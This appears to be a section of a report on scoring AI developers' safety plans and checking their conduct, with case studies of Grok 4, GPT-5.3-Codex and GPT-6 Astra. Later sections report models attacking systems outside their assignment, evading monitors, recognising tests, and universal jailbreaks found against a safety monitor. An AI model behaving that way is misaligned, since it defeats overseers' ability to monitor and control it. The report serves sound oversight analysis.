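Better wording won't remove every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated AI responses, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and the disagreements followed a pattern because the experts held different views about what an AI should do for someone in distress. The same could easily happen with the criteria for protecting vulnerable users of a hosted assistant. If two readers give 25 and 75 for reasons of principle, an average of 50 represents neither opinion, so the assessor should publish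 both scores.

Some readers are also stricter than others. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, asked legal experts to judge whether documents showed compliance with the EU's AI Act. The experts had attended a training session, but one was still consistently harsh and another consistently generous. Leaving those two out would have raised a measure of agreement from 0.651 to 0.786. Marino and colleagues were right to keep them in, because removing the people who disagree can make any scoring scheme look reliable.

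A reader's general opinion of a company can also affect individual scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) suggests looking for unusually similar scores on largely unrelated subjects. Its own raters' individual scores weren't kept, so nobody could calculate how well the raters agreed. A simple precaution against halo effects is to score every developer on one criterion before moving on to the next criterion, ideally with the companies' names removed.

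### Language models as scorers

A language model can read twelve plans in minutes, so assessors will want to use one. Marino and colleagues had ten models judge the same 120 documents as the legal experts, on a five-point scale. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert on all but seven documents. The worst, o3 mini, scored 54.2% of the documents higher than the experts did and only 1.7% of them lower. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be "harsh" and "critical" lowered its scores but also made them less accurate.

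Those results may overstate the models' ability. A language model wrote the documents, following instructions to include particular faults. A real safety plan may have faults that its writers tried to hide or never noticed.

Other studies are less encouraging. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal examination. It roughly agreed with the human examiners on style but marked substance too generously, missing many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) reports that a model comparing AI safety documents was off by one to two points on a five-point scale, although the human raters mostly agreed with each other. The lack of worked examples or a detailed scoring guide may explain the gap.

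The choice of model matters as well. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three leading models marked research plans, and the kappas between them ranged from 0.37 to 0.42. On one item, whether a plan was free of ethical problems, they agreed more than 90% of the time but had a kappa below 0.25. Nearly all the plans were ethically sound, so a model could have agreed with the others most of the time by approving everything. High agreement could mislead an assessor in the same way on a criterion where almost every developer scores 0.

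Most of these models are now old. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with human raters about as well as two humans agreed with each other. But the task was scoring AI models' answers to test questions, which is easier than deciding what a company has committed to.

For now, a language model is most useful for finding passages. Wang and colleagues used one to search for sources, then checked every link themselves. The assessor could also use a model to generate objections to each agreed score, in case the readers missed something. Before replacing one of the readers with a model, the assessor should test it on plans that people have already scored. The assessor should also avoid a conflict of interest, since the companies that make the best models are the ones whose plans need scoring.

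### Tarn's plan under three sets of weights

Suppose Tarn has improved its promise about request filters and now says it won't release its large model until skilled testers get past the filter in fewer than one attempt in 100. Two readers have scored the new plan on six subjects. Containment means limits on what a system can reach and do, and tamper resistance means how well the protections survive when someone alters the model. Each subject's score is the average of its scores on several criteria. Tarn got 10 for tamper resistance because it scored 50 on one of the five criteria and 0 on the other four.

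| Subject | Tarn's score | Weight for assistant | Weight for agent | Weight for downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | 75 | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Misuse safeguards | 75 | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Containment | 25 | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| Monitoring | 50 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Tamper resistance | 10 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Governance | 50 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weighted score | | 63.75 | 50 | 42.75 |

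To get the agent's score, the assessor multiplies each of Tarn's scores by the agent's weight for that subject and adds the results. These are 15 for capability testing, 11.25 for misuse safeguards, 8.75 for containment, 10 for monitoring and 5 for governance, for a total of 50.

If all six subjects counted equally, the plan would score 47.5 for every class. Prabhakar and colleagues use equal weights by default because they are transparent and stop an evaluator from adjusting the weights to favour someone. They allow other weights if the evaluator declares and justifies them before scoring and also reports the equal-weight result.

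However, equal weights can give a subject too much influence. They would make tamper resistance a sixth of the assistant's score, although nobody outside Tarn has the assistant's model weights to tamper with. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats equal weights as suitable for a general overview but recommends that buyers choose weights to suit their own use. One way to do this is to compare subjects in pairs. For an agent, the assessor asks a panel whether containment matters more than monitoring, and by how much, then repeats the question for every other pair and converts the answers into percentages. The panel should have the risk profile to refer to as it answers.

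Changing the weights solves only part of the problem. Tarn scored 75 for misuse safeguards because of a filter that runs on its own servers. The filter doesn't protect the downloadable model, but the score still adds 7.5 points to that model's total in the table. If the readers rescore misuse safeguards for the downloadable model alone, they might give 10, for a licence that forbids harmful use and refusals that would stop only a casual user. The model's total would then fall from 42.75 to 36.25.

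So the readers should score a subject separately for each class whenever the safeguards work differently between classes. They can use one score for governance, which belongs to the common core.

### Floors

A weighted average lets a developer make up for a dangerous gap with good work elsewhere. A plan that scored 0 on containment and 100 on everything else would get 65 for its agent. That is slightly higher than Tarn's score for its assistant, even though the developer would have promised nothing about limiting what its agent can do.

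The assessor can prevent this by setting a floor, which is a minimum score that a plan must reach on a critical criterion or group of criteria, whatever it scores elsewhere. Suppose the floor is 50 on containment for agents and on tamper resistance for downloadable models. Tarn's agent scores 25 and its downloadable model scores 10, so neither class passes. The assessor still publishes their weighted scores, because Tarn will want to know whether it is getting closer to passing.

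The assessor should set only a few floors, and should set them before reading the plan. With a floor, a low score on a small part of the benchmark can fail the whole class, so a single scoring mistake can matter much more.

The assessor also needs a rule for criteria that nobody can score. Tarn might, for example, put everything about tamper resistance in a confidential appendix. If the assessor then leaves the subject out and increases the other weights in proportion, the downloadable model's score rises from 36.25 to 53.75, so Tarn gains 17.5 points by hiding the most important part of its plan. Prabhakar and colleagues don't report an overall score when they can't score an entire category. The assessor should likewise give a class no score, and no pass, until someone can check every subject that has a floor.

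### How much the result depends on the assessor

Reasonable people could choose different weights for the agent. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from misuse safeguards to containment would lower the agent's score from 50 to 45, and moving 10 points the other way would raise it to 55.

A disagreement between readers can matter more. Suppose the second reader had given containment 50 instead of 25, perhaps because Tarn promises to ask for approval of "sensitive" actions and this reader took that to include payments. The agent's score would rise by 8.75 points to 58.75. The agent would also reach the floor, so a different reading of one word would change the verdict from a fail to a pass.

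This fits the study of environmental and social ratings, where differences in measurement caused far more disagreement than differences in weight. The assessor should therefore spend the most time on scores close to a floor, and a third reader should check any item where the first two readers' scores fall on opposite sides of a floor. If the wording is still unclear, the lower score stands, and Tarn can write down which actions it means.

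Combining the two kinds of uncertainty gives the agent a range of scores, from 45 with the stricter weights and reader to 61.25 with the more lenient ones. A rival's agent that scores 53 falls within that range, so its score is little evidence that its plan is better or worse.

### Different averages, different winners

The method of averaging can also change the ranking of real companies. SaferAI gave Anthropic's older policy 26% for risk identification, 21% for analysis and evaluation, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance. OpenAI's plan got 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%.

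| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 34 | 33 | Anthropic |
| Geometric mean | 32.4 | 33.0 | OpenAI |
| Minimum | 21 | 28 | OpenAI |

Stelling and colleagues used the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. With this method, a point counts the same wherever a developer earns it, so Anthropic's 14-point lead in governance makes up for being behind in identification and analysis.

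To get the geometric mean, the assessor multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root. The effect of changing a score depends on the percentage change, so raising a 21 to 22 helps more than raising a 49 to 50. A developer therefore gains most by working on its weakest area. A single 0 makes the result 0, which is harsh if the 0 is for something minor.

Using the minimum means treating a plan as only as good as its weakest part, so higher scores elsewhere don't help. A plan that scored 28 in every dimension would tie with OpenAI's, despite scoring lower in three of them.

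The right choice depends on how the parts of a plan work together. An arithmetic mean is reasonable for safeguards that back each other up, such as a filter and a monitoring team that may catch attackers who get past it. SaferAI's dimensions are more like steps in a process. A developer that never identifies a danger won't measure it or build safeguards against it, however good its board is. That is an argument for the geometric mean or the minimum, although a low score for identification usually means that a developer has missed only some dangers.

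For scoring by class, an arithmetic mean with a few floors is easier to explain than a geometric mean and has most of the same effect. The geometric mean would lower the score of Tarn's assistant only from 64 to 62, but that of its downloadable model from 36 to 24. With a floor, Tarn can see directly that the problem is tamper resistance.

Anthropic's lead under the ordinary average also depends on the weights. Governance makes up a quarter of SaferAI's total. If it made up less than about 19%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Prabhakar and colleagues advise against treating a small difference as meaningful until the evaluators' agreement is known and the result has held under other weights. The one-point gap between these two plans doesn't hold under other weights, so it is fairest to call them tied.

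### Reporting the result

The assessor can put Tarn's results in a short table, with a range for each system's score. Each range comes from moving 10 points of weight in either direction between two important subjects. These are misuse safeguards and monitoring for the assistant, misuse safeguards and containment for the agent, and capability testing and tamper resistance for the downloadable model. The agent's range also accounts for the second reader's higher score for containment.

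| Class | Score | Range | Floor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant | 64 | 61–66 | None | No floor to fail |
| Agent | 50 | 45–61 | Containment: 25, needs 50 | Fails, though one reader gave 50 |
| Downloadable model | 36 | 30–43 | Tamper resistance: 10, needs 50 | Fails |

The table rounds scores to whole numbers because the scoring isn't precise enough to justify decimals. Below the table, the assessor should give the plan's version and date, the equal-weight score, how often the readers agreed, and the share of criteria they could score. The assessor should also give each class a verdict on both standards, current practice and risk.

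The average of Tarn's three unrounded scores is exactly 50, which matches the agent's score but describes the other two poorly. It would lead a hospital that wanted the assistant to underrate it, and a member of the public worried about the downloadable model to overrate that model. The average also does not show that two of the three classes failed. If Tarn withdrew the downloadable model, its average would rise to about 57, even though none of its promises had improved and the copies people had already downloaded were just as dangerous as before.

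Weighting the classes by revenue or number of users wouldn't help much, because Tarn's downloadable model may earn nothing and a single user could cause a disaster with it.

A single total does less harm when a developer has only one class of system, or when its classes score about the same and pass their floors. It can also help an investor following one company over several years, as long as the company's products and the benchmark stay the same. For anything that applies to the whole company, such as who can stop a release, the assessor can publish the score for the common core. If a newspaper wants one line about Tarn, the most useful is that its plan fails for two of its three systems.

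## Checking the plan against what the developer does

Tarn fails two floors, but it could pass both by rewriting its plan in an afternoon, without changing its agent or its downloadable model. The text score measures only what Tarn has promised, so the assessor needs a separate conduct score to measure whether Tarn keeps those promises.

The two scores can differ in either direction. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer may do more than it writes down, since detailed commitments could expose it to legal liability. A careful company then gets a low text score. Another developer may make strong promises mainly for its reputation and not follow through. Outsiders can't reliably distinguish the two without independent audits, but some promises leave public evidence that an assessor can check.

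### How to do a conduct check

The assessor checks one release at a time, such as a new version of Tarn's agent, against the plan as it stood on the release date. The developer may also have made promises outside that plan. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code, but its older Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond the law. A regulator may find these extra practices harder to enforce, but the assessor should check both documents. The assessor should also look for agreements with officials, because state attorneys general have secured commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

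Next, the assessor lists each promise separately and selects the ones that apply to this release. Tarn's promise to test altered copies before it posts weights doesn't apply to an update of its agent. Before looking for evidence, the assessor writes down what would count as keeping each promise that does apply. If Tarn promised to retest the agent whenever it adds a tool, the assessor should look for a test of the agent with the new tool, dated before customers got that tool.

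The system card is usually the best place to start, followed by reports from outside testers, audits, incident reports, court documents and journalism. A developer's claims of success need supporting data, but its admissions that it fell short are strong evidence because it has little reason to invent them. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring hadn't covered all the training runs in which models used tools.

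Accusations also need checking, even official ones. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states accused OpenAI in a letter of failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment really was isolated. The letter cites press reports, so it is a good source of questions but shouldn't determine a score by itself.

The assessor then marks each promise kept, broken or unverifiable. A promise is unverifiable if the evidence is missing or secret, or if the promise is too vague to test. The developer should get a chance to supply evidence before the assessor publishes the marks.

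Suppose 20 promises apply to Tarn's agent, and the assessor marks 8 kept, 2 broken and 10 unverifiable. Tarn kept 80% of the promises that anyone could check, but its true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if it broke all the others, to 90%, if it kept them all. The assessor should therefore publish all three counts instead of one percentage. The assessor should also describe the broken promises, because publishing a report a week late is much less serious than leaving an agent unmonitored.

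As with the text, the assessor scores company-wide promises once and the rest separately for each class.

### What studies of adherence have found

The simplest promise to check is the one companies made at Seoul to publish a safety plan. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025, but they include Cohere, whose plan came last in SaferAI's scoring.

The eight White House commitments that Wang and colleagues scored are more varied. The researchers turned them into 30 questions. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored 0.

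The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, because Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had disclosed. In a conduct check, most of those zeros would be "unverifiable". The distinction matters to a customer, who might ask a silent company for evidence but would have good reason to avoid one that had broken its promise.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues report, it had committed in its plan to share evaluation results. xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated August 2025, so the public did get results, but only after people had been using the model for weeks. An assessor would mark the promise broken if xAI had promised the results at release. If it had set no date, the assessor could only record that they came late.

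An assessor also has to choose which version of the plan to use. xAI didn't release the final version of its plan until August. The earlier draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, but xAI removed them from the final version. An assessor who used the final text would miss this. The assessor should check the release against the draft, because that was the only version the public had when Grok 4 came out. The result should be labelled as a check against a draft, since xAI could fairly say that a draft isn't a firm commitment.

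### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment if the company uses a model at that level internally on a large scale.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have those safeguards. The group said this violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own plans. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said its plan requires the safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

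OpenAI based its reading on the phrase "in conjunction with", which appears in a table in the plan, in the column that explains the risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls the plan's wording "ambiguous" and promises to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

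OpenAI admits in the same card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also admits that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it says wouldn't be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

If the Midas Project's reading of the promise is right, OpenAI's own description of its monitoring suggests that OpenAI broke it. OpenAI reads the promise as applying only if the model had an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure well, which would leave outsiders unable to verify whether it was broken. Neither reading supports marking the promise as "kept".

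OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy even though it couldn't measure autonomy reliably. OpenAI had some grounds for the second decision, including expert judgement and monitoring that suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But a cautious developer would have applied the same rule to both.

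California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding on the allegation appears to be public. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that models that had operated independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy. His argument is a good reason to ask which safeguards applied to those models, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

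An assessor would record this dispute under internal systems. Customers who use GPT-5.3-Codex as an agent have better evidence about how it is restricted. OpenAI says the agent works in an isolated environment, with no network access and no permission to edit files outside the project unless the user allows it. A single conduct mark for the release would hide this difference in evidence.

### GPT-6 Astra

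For a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

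Several experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) thought OpenAI had already built such a model by July, since the models in the Hugging Face attack appeared to meet the definition. Johnston agreed but acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the flaws those models exploited were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold.

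Astra, which OpenAI says wasn't involved in that attack, is a clearer case because OpenAI itself eventually rated it Critical. The table follows OpenAI's account in its post on pacing development, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It can't rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security controls |
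| 18 August | It has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run is on hold, but some Astra work continues |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and says the safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work |

Besides changing a label, OpenAI delayed research, isolated its training environments more strictly and extended its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. But it never stopped all development of Astra, and whether it kept its promise depends on how one reads the plan.

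It is unclear when the duty to halt began. If it began with the Critical rating on 1 September, OpenAI already had its safeguards in place and there was nothing left to halt. But a developer could then avoid a halt by postponing the rating until its safeguards were ready. It is better to count from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI used the same test when it decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

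The other difficulty is the word "specified". Read literally, it only required OpenAI to decide what the safeguards should be, and the company announced a list of stricter controls on 7 August. Others might read the promise as a commitment to stop development until the safeguards were working. They would say OpenAI broke it, because some work continued while the company was still moving other work to the new controls. Outsiders also can't see exactly which work continued or what standard it met. The fairest mark is "unverifiable", with both readings given beside it.

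OpenAI's promise to publish its findings with each major release is much easier to check. OpenAI made the promise when it announced the current version of its plan, and kept it by publishing a system card with Astra. It also logs changes to the card, so readers can see what it added after the release (OpenAI, 2026).

The promise that safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard cybersecurity tasks with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

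These are real improvements, but they don't establish how much risk remains. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, which also ran without the filters, a pre-release version of Astra still attacked targets outside its assignment in more than a quarter of runs. The tests differed, so both results can be right. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. Transformer adds that Astra is remarkably good at recognising tests, so it might behave better in them than elsewhere.

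*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the current version of the plan, complained that the plan wasn't much of a commitment because OpenAI hadn't said how much assurance its safeguards needed to provide. Without a required level of assurance, an assessor can confirm that OpenAI ran tests and reached a decision, but can't say whether the decision met the commitment.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence of caution, but it's hard to connect to a particular promise. The assessor should mention such decisions beside the conduct score but not count them as promises kept, because OpenAI could choose differently next time without breaking its word.

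### What outside reviewers can add

A compliance review checks whether the developer followed its procedure. The reviewer might confirm that Tarn tested its agent before release, that the right executive signed the decision, and that Tarn published a system card on time. An audit of substance checks whether the result was any good. The auditor might repeat the tests, try to defeat the safeguards, and decide whether Tarn's evidence supports its conclusion.

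A developer and an outside evaluator can reach very different verdicts on the same release. OpenAI commissioned two campaigns of attacks on the monitor that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers in one campaign spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and found six that worked on all the sample requests. OpenAI decided that these weren't a reason to delay the release and said it would fix them. The UK's AI Security Institute then found its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on about 78% of the test requests when the testers could try each one up to 200 times.

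A compliance reviewer could report that OpenAI had tested its safeguards and invited a government to test them, and that its Safety Advisory Group had concluded they were sufficient. An auditor would have to ask whether the group was right. OpenAI argues that new jailbreaks are hard to find, that it can detect and ban people who use them, and that it can fix them quickly once they become public. The auditor could check those claims by measuring how long an attacker's account lasts before it is banned, which an outsider reading the system card can't do.

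*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish thorough audits from superficial ones. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A developer that advertises an "independent audit" would then have to say which level the audit reached.

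Different classes of system need different audits. For a downloadable model, the most important audit happens before release. An agent can get new tools every month, so a single audit soon goes out of date. For internal systems, the auditor needs access during development, since a dangerous model may never reach the public.

### Fines and enforcement

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own plan. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that the answer could depend on one phrase. Johnston describes the law's requirements as very low, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

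Paying a fine of that size may also be cheaper than complying, given the cost of large training runs and constant monitoring. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company might lose customers after a public finding. Even so, the maximum fine alone gives a developer little reason to delay an important release.

The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap because it fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and now wants a tougher law. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026.

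States can also use older laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The state alleges that the company used deceptive practices in launching ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings. Such a case doesn't depend on how a safety plan defines a threshold. An assessor should treat the claims as allegations until a court has tested them.

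The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Illinois, annual independent audits begin in 2028. These audits could supply much of the evidence that checks on developers' conduct now lack, if the auditors examine substance as well as procedure and publish enough of what they find.

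### How developers could game the scores

A conduct score gives companies a reason to promise less, as does a law that punishes them for breaking their promises. If Tarn deleted the two promises it broke and the ten that nobody could check, it could score eight out of eight at its next release without being any safer.

The best protection is to publish the text and conduct scores together, because deleting the promises would lower Tarn's text score. The assessor should also list withdrawn promises in the next conduct check, so that readers can see what Tarn no longer has to do. The conduct check should cover only promises that match a criterion in the benchmark, or Tarn could improve its record by making easy promises, such as publishing a blog post every month.

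A developer can still start with a vague plan. The plan's text will score low, but the developer will never have to explain a broken promise. Some companies may prefer that, particularly if they can be fined for breaking a promise but not for a low score. An assessor can only make the vagueness obvious, but a regulator could remove the advantage by setting minimum requirements that don't depend on what the company chose to promise.

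Polished documents are the opposite problem. Once a benchmark is public, a developer can hire a consultant, or ask a language model, to write a plan that satisfies every line of it. The assessor can treat a new promise as provisional until a release has tested it. Keeping the criteria secret would also make such plans harder to write, but it would prevent honest developers from learning what to improve. If Tarn adds a list of actions that need approval, its agent's text score rises at once, but the assessor notes that nobody has yet seen Tarn follow the rule. A promise about what happens at a Critical threshold remains untested until a model reaches it, which may be too late to discover that the developer didn't mean it.

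Checking conduct can also put candid developers at a disadvantage. Critics could use OpenAI's own system card against it because OpenAI had admitted that its monitoring was inadequate for some purposes. A developer that publishes nothing gives its critics much less to work with. If a finding of "unverifiable" did not count against a developer, publishing nothing would be the safest policy.

The rule for text that nobody can score also applies here, so the class doesn't pass if there is no evidence on whether the developer kept a promise that bears on a floor. A developer that reports its own failure should get credit under the criterion on incident reporting, but the broken promise still counts, because otherwise a developer could excuse any failure by reporting it.

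Some evidence has to stay private. OpenAI left details out of its public account of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards because they might help attackers, which is a reasonable concern. An auditor who has seen such details can confirm that the developer kept its promise without making the details public. The assessor should accept that confirmation if the developer names the auditor, discloses what the auditor was allowed to examine, and had no power to change the findings.
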